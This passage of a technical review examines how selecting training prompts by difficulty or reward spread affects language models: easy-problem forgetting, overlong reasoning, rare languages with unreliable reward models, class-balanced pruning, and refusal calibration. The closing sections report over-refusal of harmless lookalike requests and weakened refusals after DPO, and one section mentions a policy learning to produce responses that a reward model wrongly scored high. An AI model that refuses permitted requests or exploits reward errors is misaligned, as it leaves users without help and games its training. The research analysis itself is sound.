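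A later paper with the same lead author, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026), tested hard-only training more directly, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It divided a set of mathematics problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them and trained a separate copy of the model on each part. After 512 steps, the hard-only copy had a Pass@128 of 94.5% on MATH-500, against 94.3% for the base model and 92.5% for the easy-only copy. When the hard-only run continued to 2,048 steps, average accuracy on MATH-500 fell. Pass@128 also fell on problems the base model could solve, but rose on those it had never solved.

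Part of that last contrast is automatic, because results on a problem with no recorded successes can't get worse. But that part would be the same at every checkpoint, so it doesn't explain why the gap widened with training.

In a small experiment in the same paper, the researchers controlled what the model found easy by pretraining an image classifier on handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it with GRPO mainly on the rare digits. Pass@k improved at first and then fell, while the loss on the common digits rose steadily. This clearly shows that practice on hard cases can worsen performance on easy ones, although a digit classifier is very different from a chatbot.

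Qin and colleagues found almost no such erosion in a larger model. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which handles images and text, on problems that a smaller model had failed four times out of four. They also sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after training:

| Base model's success rate | Problems | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
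| Over 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% |

The drop in the top row is too small to mean much. The 87 problems in that row are there because the base model did well on them, so retesting the unchanged base model would probably have given a slightly lower score too. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.3%. This result is more reassuring because the run had no KL penalty to keep the model close to the base model. However, the training problems were hard for the smaller model, and some were probably easy for the model being trained.

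Qin and colleagues also counted validation problems that the policy had solved at an earlier check but currently got wrong. Under GRPO, this count reached about 190 of the roughly 500 problems ever solved, and it kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. They read this as new gains offset by losses, but the count is the number of problems ever solved minus the number currently solved, and the number ever solved grows by luck even when success rates stay constant. A problem with a constant 30% success rate has a 97% chance of being solved at least once in ten checks, and a 70% chance of being wrong at any given check. The 64-sample comparison is much better evidence, and it shows that performance on easy problems held up.

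Training only on hard problems for long enough can make a model forget how to solve easy ones, but the best measurement in a mid-sized model showed no clear decline.

### Long answers to simple questions

Models that reason at length before answering often do so when the question doesn't need it. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, measured this on 1,327 simple general questions across 72 subjects, plus 133 easy mathematics problems. One question is how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. They kept a general question only if Llama 4 Maverick answered it correctly eight times out of eight, so the benchmark consists largely of the kind of prompt that is discarded by a filter that keeps only prompts with mixed outcomes.

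Some of the 33 models they tested can answer with or without a separate stretch of thinking:

| Model | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 |

Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as hundreds of tokens spent without better performance. But in their own results, thinking roughly halved the errors of Qwen3-8B and cut those of Sonnet 4 by almost three quarters. The absolute gains are small for the larger models. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), which covers 14 models on simple queries, likewise found the largest benefit in models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

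Reasoning training doesn't always make models think at length about easy questions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used 154 thinking tokens on the same benchmark and was 97.1% accurate, while Mistral's Magistral Small used 3,303 and was 95.7% accurate. *OckBench* (2025) found that nine configurations of OpenAI reasoning models generally used fewer tokens on easier problems.

Newer measurements still show this waste. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had reached their final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compared six models on four groups of benchmarks and found the highest overthinking ratio, 78.8%, on MATH-500, which is probably the easiest of the four.

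None of this identifies the cause. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect heavy post-training on mathematics, because models did much more thinking on questions with numerical answers, even simple factual ones. But they tested finished models and didn't vary the training data.

### Do easy problems keep answers short?

*Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' long answers to the removal of easy problems from training. Hard problems need long solutions, so a model trained only on them earns its rewards with long answers and may learn to write at length whatever the question. Including easy problems would counteract this, because the model would also be rewarded for short, correct solutions.

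They support the argument with an identity from information theory. If $X$ is the problem, $Y$ the final answer and $Z_t$ the first $t$ tokens of the response, then

$$H(Y \mid X, Z_t) - H(Y \mid X, Z_{t+1}) \ge 0,$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. On average, then, each extra token leaves the answer at least as predictable as before. But a model can become more certain of a wrong answer, and only correct answers earn a reward, so the identity doesn't show that longer responses pay.

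The main argument also has a gap. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so correct answers to a hard problem gain no advantage from their length if all the answers are long. GRPO favors longer answers only if they are more often correct than shorter answers to the same problem, and they can be less often correct. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter model and ranked them from shortest to longest. Accuracy was stable among the shorter answers and declined after the tenth.

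Hard problems could still lengthen answers because the original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a correction of 0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 if it has 10,000. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less, and hard problems produce more wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes changes in length to both the loss function and the rewards, which depend partly on the training data. In its experiments, the same model's answers grew longer when the model was trained on two datasets together and became much shorter when it was trained on only one of them.

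Bounhar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per problem and cutting each off at about 16,000 tokens. The first stage ran for 1,050 steps on a set weighted towards moderately easy problems. The second added 255 steps on 14,500 problems of increasing difficulty, with the same token limit. They tested the models with up to 42,000 tokens per answer. The tests included AIME25, a hard school competition; GSM-Plus, a set of reworded grade-school problems; and IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions.

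| Benchmark | Accuracy: original | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Average tokens: original | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 |
| IFEval | 38.6% | 39.9% | 39.5% | 2,074 | 2,013 | 1,950 |

On AIME25, the final model used 56% fewer tokens and solved 21 of the 30 problems, one fewer than the original. On MATH-500, it used 42% fewer tokens but solved 12 fewer of the 500 problems, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Answers on GSM-Plus, the easiest of the mathematics benchmarks, became 19% longer after the first stage and were still 6% longer at the end. The method greatly shortened answers to difficult problems but not to simple ones, where long answers are hardest to justify. MBZUAI's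 project page *Shorter but not Worse* reports a similar halving of length on AIME25 for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Bounhar and colleagues also removed from their training set every problem that the starting model solved on all 16 attempts, while keeping those it never solved. This filter would have removed a routine request that the model always handles well, so their result is only about problems it sometimes fails.

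The experiment also does not separate the effect of easy problems from that of the token limit. At the start of training, the limit cut off more than 15% of the responses, and a response without a final answer scores zero, so the limit alone rewards shorter answers. A run on only hard problems under the same limit would separate the two effects, but Bounhar and colleagues do not report one.

*DLER* (2025) comes closer, comparing training with and without *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling under a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. Without this filter, easy prompts came to dominate and answers levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, shorter than with it. This supports the idea that easy prompts shorten answers, although *DLER* presents the shortening as a fault because half the token limit went unused. The filter also removes prompts on which every response fails, so easy prompts may not account for the whole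 difference.

The token limit also affects answer length. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, found that answers to problems the model had already solved kept getting longer during training. Training with a limit of 32,000 tokens produced answers nearly twice as long as training with a limit of 16,000, with only marginal gains in reward. Training on difficult problems doesn't always make answers longer. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained on sets of four competition problems, with average success rates from 16% to 37.5%, gave shorter answers as they became more accurate. Easy data probably helps to keep answers short, but we don't know how much of the reduction Bounhar and colleagues measured comes from it.

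### The case for leaving easy prompts out

Continuing to train a model on problems it already solves uses computation and may do little to improve it. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. The share of problems with at least seven correct responses rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the sampling eventually went to problems that the model had nearly mastered. Between the fifth pass and the last, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on new problems from MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

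It also seems to have had a cost. On two harder benchmarks over the same period, single-attempt accuracy went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues explain that further training on a solved problem concentrates probability on the solutions that the model already favours, at the expense of rarer ones. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct response out of eight, Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Updating only on problems with higher success rates made it fall, and the higher the success rate, the larger the fall. (Eight failures can produce an update here because Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer −1, provided that the algorithm doesn't subtract the group's average as GRPO does.)

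This is a good argument if a developer wants a model to solve new kinds of problems. It matters less for everyday requests, where the user normally sees one answer and benefits little from the model having rarer ways of reaching it.

Models may also keep easy skills without practice because reinforcement learning changes them relatively little. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared published models with linear approximations built around their starting points. The approximations were close for four models trained by reinforcement learning (KL divergence between 0.04 and 0.13) and poor for two trained by supervised fine-tuning (12.7 and 17.9). The supervised models had often started further from their targets and differed in their data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a reason to be more careful about removing easy examples from supervised data, as Meta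 did for Llama 4, than from reinforcement learning data. The approximation also became less accurate when training on only hard examples continued for long enough, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell in the same runs.

### Preference training and tone

Hong and colleagues provide the closest evidence from preference training. They took problems on which all 16 of a model's answers were correct, labelled the shortest answer as preferred and the longest as rejected, and trained on about 800 such pairs for 50 steps. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and their training objective, called LCPO, is a relative of DPO. They repeated the experiment with problems that the model solved sometimes or never:

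| Training problems | MATH-500: accuracy | Tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| Always solved | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |
| Sometimes solved | 91.8% | 2,468 | 92.7% | 1,068 |
| Never solved | 92.0% | 3,130 | 92.5% | 1,364 |
| All of these | 91.8% | 2,954 | 92.3% | 1,180 |

Training on the always-solved problems cut answer length by more than half on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy changed little. Ordinary DPO on the same problems cut answer length by 33% on MATH-500 and 37% on GSM8K.

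A score based on correctness would have ranked these problems last, since all 16 answers to each received the same reward. But they were the most useful for teaching brevity, because their answers still differed in length, so whether a prompt is informative depends on what the developers want to teach.

Hong and colleagues attribute the pattern to the length of the preferred answers, which averaged 2,232 tokens for the always-solved problems. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the preferred answers for the sometimes-solved and never-solved problems were almost equally long (3,637 and 3,681 tokens on average), but the resulting models' answers on MATH-500 differed by more than 600 tokens. The preference labels came from counting tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what human judges would have preferred.

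Changes in style are harder to measure than changes in length, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* documents one. Qwen2.5-Math models can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. During GRPO they gradually stopped using code, which had been less successful on the training problems. On Minerva, a benchmark where code had worked better, their accuracy fell on the problems they used to solve with code. So a style that works well on the training prompts can spread to prompts where it works less well. Tone might spread in the same way. If a reward model favours detailed, heavily structured answers to hard questions, the policy may begin to answer a question about boiling eggs with headings and caveats, though none of these experiments tested that.

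Removing easy prompts could also do more harm in preference training than in training with verifiable rewards. Discarding a mathematics problem on which every answer is correct loses little. But when two answers about boiling eggs are both correct, a human judge can still prefer the one that is warmer or gets to the point sooner, and discarding the prompt loses that preference. To test for this harm directly, researchers could train two models from the same checkpoint on the same number of preference labels, one with easy everyday prompts and one without, and then ask people to compare their answers to ordinary requests. Neither Bounhar and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues made such a comparison, and Meta's announcement of Llama 4 doesn't include one.

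## What happens to rare subjects and languages?

The pool may hold few prompts on rare subjects or in rare languages to begin with. Easy everyday requests, by contrast, are plentiful, but a filter drops them because the model already handles them. If 20 of 100,000 prompts are in Maltese, a random draw of 5,000 includes one of them on average, and none 36% of the time. Informativeness scores for rare prompts are also less reliable, because the reward model was trained on little data from the subject or language. Most of the evidence concerns languages, since researchers can translate one set of prompts and compare the results directly.

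### How an unreliable score misleads selection

Suppose a response of true quality $q$ gets the score

$$r = aq + e,$$

where $a$ is the reward model's sensitivity to quality and $e$ is a random error with variance $s^2$. If the quality of responses to a prompt has variance $v$, the reward spread over many responses is $a^2v + s^2$. If quality and error are also normally distributed, the reward model ranks two responses correctly with probability

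$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{a^2v}{a^2v+s^2}}.$$

Three invented reward models show what can happen when $v = 0.04$:

| Reward model in this language | $a$ | $s$ | Reward spread | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 1 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 85% |
| Insensitive, with little noise | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.0025 | 80% |
| Insensitive and noisy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.092 | 54% |

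When noise is low, a selector that favours high spread drops the language's prompts, so the language becomes a missed cluster. That is a waste, because the reward model still ranks 80% of pairs correctly.

When the noise is high, the same selector picks the language's prompts first. They look almost twice as informative as prompts in the well-trained language, although the reward model ranks their responses little better than chance. If the reward model also supplies the preference labels, nearly half the labels in any quota for the language will be wrong. If a fluent speaker supplies the labels, the high spread is useful because it directs the speaker to prompts whose responses the reward model can't rank reliably.

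### Reward models outside English

Reward models are less accurate outside English, some of them much less. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an English test for reward models and measured how often 25 models preferred the better of two responses. Language models prompted to act as judges lost 3% on average compared with English. Models trained to output a score and DPO models used as implicit reward models lost more than 8%, and the worst of them lost more than 13%.

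The averages hide large differences between languages. One trained reward model, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, was 79.8% accurate in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Tülu 2 13B DPO scored 73.6% in German but only 57.5% in Farsi, not far above chance. GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Some of the gap may come from the test, which Gureja and colleagues translated with Google Translate and then had people check. Switching from a weaker translation system to Google Translate raised accuracy by 1 to 3%.

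*mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models still do worse outside English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared the 50 best reward models on its test and found that they were less accurate and varied more in languages with less training text. A selector that scores informativeness by disagreement between reward models would therefore tend to pick prompts in those languages, whereas one that relies on a single reward model would skip them if that model gives similar scores to different responses.

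In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same content in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between score and amount of web text was −0.81. One reward model scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked the better answer first in both languages.

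The reward spread and the reward margin depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a constant bonus for a language doesn't change them. The bonus does affect which prompts are kept if developers drop a prompt as solved once its average score passes a fixed threshold. Such a rule would remove prompts in low-resource languages too early. With a single threshold set at the median score, the share of responses that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

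Correcting each language's scores by a constant closed 60.9% of this gap on average. Part of the gap remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. A single ranking of all prompts by reward spread would therefore favour some languages regardless of how much a model could learn from their prompts. Ranking prompts separately within each language avoids comparing spreads across languages, but the noisiest prompts would still come first. Zhou and colleagues measured only the scores and didn't test their effect on prompt selection.

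### Data pruning and the weakest classes

The best controlled evidence on what selection does to weak strata comes from image classification. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, compared random pruning with five methods that score labelled images and discard the least useful:

- EL2N keeps images on which a briefly trained network makes large errors.
- GraNd keeps images that produce large gradients in such a network.
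- Forgetting keeps images that the network repeatedly learns and then gets wrong again.
- Dynamic Uncertainty keeps images for which the predicted probability of the correct class fluctuates during training.
- CoreSet keeps a set of images that together cover the variety in the data.

Researchers removed images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, four standard collections of labelled photographs, and trained new networks on the rest. The pruning method Dynamic Uncertainty was arguably the best for average accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it did very badly on the worst class. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. It sacrificed the hardest classes, which has little effect on average accuracy over 100 classes.

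The other methods usually pruned easy classes more heavily than hard ones, as they should, but this seldom improved performance on the worst class compared with training on the full dataset. Vysogorets and colleagues explain why using two classes whose examples follow overlapping bell curves, one twice as wide as the other. With equal numbers of examples, a classifier that draws a boundary between them gets 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide class wrong. If developers randomly discard examples of the narrow class until the wide class has twice as many, the boundary moves and both error rates become 9.1%. Score-based pruning may instead discard the most typical examples, near the centre of each curve. This also changes the class sizes, but it leaves the region where the curves overlap unchanged, so the boundary doesn't move.

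Their own method, DRoP, therefore sets a quota for each class and prunes randomly within it. Let class $k$ have $N_k$ of the $N$ examples, and let $r_k$ be a preliminary model's accuracy on that class in separate validation data. To keep a fraction $d$ of the whole dataset, DRoP keeps a fraction

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j (1-r_j)\frac{N_j}{N},$$

of class $k$. If $d_k$ comes out above 1, DRoP keeps the whole class and shares the surplus among the others by the same rule. For example, suppose a dataset has 900 examples of a class with 90% accuracy and 100 of a class with 60% accuracy, and the developers want to keep 200. Then $Z = 0.13$, and DRoP keeps about 138 of the first class and 62 of the second. The weaker class goes from 10% of the data to 31%.

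| Images kept | CIFAR-100: average accuracy | Worst class | TinyImageNet: average accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0% | 35.8% | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| 50%, GraNd | 58.5% | 31.7% | 48.7% | 12.4% |
| 50%, Forgetting | 65.2% | 34.0% | 48.1% | 9.5% |
| 50%, random | 64.8% | 30.1% | 53.6% | 10.0% |
| 50%, random with DRoP quotas | 63.7% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| 30%, GraNd | 40.4% | 12.3% | 30.4% | 1.0% |
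| 30%, Forgetting | 56.1% | 26.3% | 25.9% | 1.0% |
| 30%, random | 59.1% | 24.7% | 47.8% | 8.7% |
| 30%, random with DRoP quotas | 57.2% | 34.3% | 45.8% | 16.2% |

Compared with plain random pruning, the quotas lowered average accuracy by one to two points and raised the worst class's accuracy by 7.5 to 15 points. With half the training images, the worst class did better than with all of them. These results are averages of three runs, and the worst class in CIFAR-100 has only about 50 test images, so one image changes its accuracy by about two points. But the quotas also raised the worst class's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same pruning levels, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

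Light pruning can help weak classes even without quotas. Vysogorets and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pote and colleagues, which found that weak classes improved when EL2N removed 10 to 20% of the data. In their own experiments, Vysogorets and colleagues got mixed results from removing 20% with GraNd. The worst class rose from 35.8% to 39.0% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 17.8% to 15.8% on TinyImageNet.

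Classes in these datasets start out roughly equal in size, so the weak ones are hard rather than rare. To test rarity, Vysogorets and colleagues removed images from TinyImageNet so that its largest class was up to 20 times the size of its smallest. Random pruning with quotas again consistently beat EL2N, both on average accuracy and on the weakest classes. But these networks were trained from scratch. Pretraining already covers many rare subjects and languages, so a language model may lose less when preference training skips them.

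A quota based on errors also protects only strata in which the model makes many errors. In the pool of 100,000 prompts described earlier, a training set of 5,000 would contain about 699 prompts in the low-success language under DRoP's formula, 150 under random drawing and 56 under the mixed-outcome filter. But DRoP's formula would include only 0.5 harmful requests on average, because the policy already refuses 99.9% of them correctly, so these requests would need a separate minimum.

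### Preference training in one language or many

Dropping a language from preference training does less damage if the model can learn the same behaviour from other languages. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested this with Aya 23 8B, a model that already covered 23 languages but had had no preference training. They trained it on 50,000 prompts in one, five or 23 languages, and also on 230,000 prompts in 23 languages. They used DPO and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each new response with others to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the answers with those of the original model on 200 test prompts per language. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

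| Training prompts | All languages: DPO | RLOO | English: DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | +2.7 | +7.5 | +18.5 | +9.0 |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | +4.7 | +18.6 | +22.0 | +25.0 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | +9.9 | +16.0 | +8.0 | +16.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | +11.2 | +16.4 | +26.5 | +18.0 |

Training only in English helped other languages somewhat. With RLOO, training in five languages gave all of the benefit of training in 23, and the 18 languages left out had a net win rate of +19.4. With DPO, the left-out languages gained only 3.8 points, so it mattered much more which languages were in the data. One difference is that RLOO keeps generating and scoring new responses during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. The English results come from 200 prompts and have a standard error of about six points, so only the larger differences among them are meaningful.

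All 23 languages were in Aya's earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show how well preferences transfer to a language the model barely knows. The model also learned from the non-English labels to avoid sounding like a translation, which it couldn't learn from English-only data. Many pairs compared a response written directly in the language with one translated from English, and the translated response lost 91% of the time.

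More prompts in more languages didn't always help. The RLOO run on 230,000 prompts got significantly worse after half a pass through the data, while all the other runs performed best at the end. Dang and colleagues suspect that the reward model gave high scores to bad responses for some languages and prompts, and that the policy had learned to produce those responses. If so, adding prompts in a rare language is risky until the reward model can score responses in that language reliably.

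*CroCo* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for languages with little data. It used DPO to train models on pairs made from their own responses in several languages. EuroLLM-9B improved in all four low-resource languages tested, and narrowed the gap to a larger Gemma model in two of them, Galician and Maltese. Preference pairs are hard to collect in many languages, so researchers also try to transfer safety behaviour between languages, as the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes.

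Verifiable rewards take the reward model out of the comparison. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles, separately in each of 11 languages and then in all of them together. Each run used 32,000 prompts. The table gives the average gain in accuracy on new examples of the training puzzles, in percentage points:

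| Training language | Tested in French | Tested in Telugu | Tested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test | 25.6 | 31.2 | 32.2 |
| Best other language | 24.6 | 23.1 | 20.5 |
| English | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| All 11 mixed | 23.2 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Replacing French prompts with Spanish ones loses almost none of the gain in French, but even the best substitute for Swahili prompts loses more than a third of the gain in Swahili. The mixed run included roughly 2,900 Swahili prompts, yet it did only 3.4 points better in Swahili than training on English alone. A small quota may therefore recover little of what a rare language loses. Dobler and colleagues ran each setting once, but their averages cover nine models.

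Training only on a rare language also weakened other abilities. Qwen3 models trained in Swahili or Telugu got much worse at unseen tasks containing English text, but kept their performance in the training language. Losses on hard mathematics were more widespread. Averaged over the 11 single-language runs, Qwen3-4B gained 1.0 point on easy mathematics in the training language but lost 15.7 points on hard mathematics. English prompts prevented most of this loss, and the mixed data prevented less. A KL penalty might have limited the damage, but the runs had none. Developers who add prompts in a rare language should therefore keep a good share of English prompts.

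### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Instead of fixing a quota in advance, developers can let the training loss decide how much weight each group gets. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this for DPO and related methods. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimization.) If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average preference loss on group $g$, they solve

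$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1.$$

For any given policy, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so training minimises the loss of the worst-served group. In practice the weights change gradually. When the algorithm draws a pair from group $g$ and finds a loss $\ell$, it updates

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N\ell}{N_g}\right)$$

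and rescales all the weights to add up to one. Here $\eta$ is a step size, and the factor $N/N_g$ makes up for the fact that small groups come up less often. The policy then takes a gradient step in which the pair counts in proportion to $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. On small synthetic problems, their method had the lowest worst-group loss when groups differed in both size and preferences. Its advantage over inverse-size weighting was smaller when only the sizes differed. They say the method offers no significant benefit when groups are equal in size and similar in difficulty.

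Ramesh and colleagues also trained the language model Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected. Over five runs, the robust method reduced the worst country's loss and raised its accuracy. It gave more weight to the second and fifth groups. If they numbered the countries in the order they list them, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data. A group with plenty of data can still be badly served, and a quota based on size alone would miss it.

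Noisy labels are a serious difficulty for this approach. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a group's labels are randomly wrong, even a perfect model of those labels has an average loss of

$$-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

The lowest average log loss a policy can reach is about 0.20 when 5% of labels are wrong and 0.61 when 30% are wrong. A language with bad labels would therefore keep a high loss however well the policy learned it, and the algorithm would keep raising its weight. DRoP's quotas have the same weakness, since errors in the validation labels also count as model errors. Both methods work best when developers first check that the high loss comes from the model rather than the labels.

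### Relaxed thresholds in A.X K2

SK Telecom has adjusted a filter specifically to protect rare knowledge, though in pretraining and not in preference training. Its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter language model built in South Korea. The company had about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but could train on only about half. A small classifier, trained to imitate a larger model's judgements, scored each document from 0 to 4 for educational value and, in later stages of training, also for difficulty.

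SK Telecom set the threshold separately for each domain so that fields whose documents generally score low wouldn't disappear. It relaxed the thresholds further for fields made up largely of rare knowledge, accepting lower-scoring documents to keep those fields covered. The filter kept 82% of the Korean web text in the first stage and 40% of the English, but SK Telecom doesn't say how much of that difference comes from the thresholds. Its account of the filter includes no comparison with a single threshold for all fields, so it shows that a developer took the problem seriously but gives little evidence of how well the remedy works.

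### Does selection help most where labels are scarce?

Advocates of active selection can argue that it should help most in rare strata. The first hundred labels in a language improve a reward model more than the next hundred in English, and a good measure of uncertainty would direct labellers to that language without a quota. This argument holds if the score is high because the reward model hasn't learned to judge responses in that language, and if the labels come from someone who knows the language. It fails if the same reward model supplies the labels, or if the reward model is insensitive to quality in that language, because its uncertainty then appears low.

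None of the multilingual experiments tests the argument. Dang and colleagues didn't score their prompts for informativeness. Dobler and colleagues made puzzles harder as a model's success rate rose, but they did this in every run, so they have no comparison. The closest evidence is from image classification, where selection did worst when the data was scarcest. With 30% of TinyImageNet, accuracy on the worst class was 8.7% after random pruning and 1.0% after pruning with GraNd or Forgetting. A network with few examples of a class probably needs typical ones before it can learn from difficult ones. But these methods choose among images that already have labels, so they don't show what would happen if people labelled the examples that a selector chose. Tomanek and colleagues' learner eventually concentrated on the rare names, though only by accident.

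Developers can at least check whether a reward model is usable in a given language by asking fluent speakers to label 200 randomly chosen pairs and counting how often the reward model agrees. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, small enough to distinguish a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly from one that ranks 54% correctly. At Lambert's prices for human labels, the check would cost between $200 and a few thousand dollars per language.

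## What happens to refusals and to admitting ignorance?

A model that screens requests can comply with a harmful one or refuse a harmless one that resembles it, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The second error is called over-refusal. Similarly, a model can invent an answer to a question that has no known answer, or abstain from a question it could have answered. Developers have to measure both kinds of error, because a model can eliminate one by never answering and the other by always answering.

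Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses those above a threshold. Scores for harmful requests are normally distributed with mean 2, and scores for harmless requests that resemble them with mean 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the model gets 16% of each kind wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0 cuts harmful compliance to 2.3% but raises over-refusal to 50%. To get both error rates down to 2.3%, training has to move the two means 4 apart. If the training set contains only harmful prompts, the model can get a perfect score just by lowering the threshold. Adding lookalikes that the model should answer penalizes this shortcut, so calibration needs both kinds of prompt.

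### Clear cases and borderline cases

Selecting prompts by reward spread drops prompts that the policy handles consistently. In the pool of 100,000 described earlier, the filter kept about 16 of the 2,000 harmful prompts because the policy almost always refused them. It would also drop a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one if the policy always answers it well.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how this can stall GRPO. The training set had only 30 prompts, so the model saw each about 80 times. The researchers suggest that as more prompts produced eight correct refusals or eight equally helpful answers, the few with mixed results dominated the updates, but they did not report how often all eight responses scored the same. The model learned under GRPO only after they enlarged the set. Bay and Yearick mention scoring each response against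 a constant instead of the group's average, so that eight correct refusals would still produce an update.

Borderline prompts score highest for informativeness. If a model refuses a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one half the time, and the reward model recognises the refusals as errors, the spread in rewards is at its highest and the prompt is worth selecting. But the spread can also come from the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions given to one judging model. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording that left the structure and framing of the instructions unchanged.

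Suppose all the answers to a borderline prompt are equally acceptable, but a judge marks a quarter of them as harmful, more or less at random. A group of eight answers would have mixed rewards 90% of the time, and the filter would keep the prompt whenever that happened. A score based on disagreement between judges would favour the prompt too. The policy would then train on the judge's random errors, on the kind of prompt where the difference between refusing and answering matters most.

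There is some evidence from human preference data that refusals weaken when training concentrates on other things. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used DPO on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers to their own questions. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 9.1 percentage points overall, and by 15.5 points on the harmful half of XSTest, a test that pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes. When the last part of pretraining had focused on safety, refusal fell less, by 6.8 and 11.7 points. The paper didn't compare DPO with and without safety prompts, so some of the loss may come from people preferring answers that comply, which a quota of unlabelled harmful prompts wouldn't fix.

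### The hallucination tax

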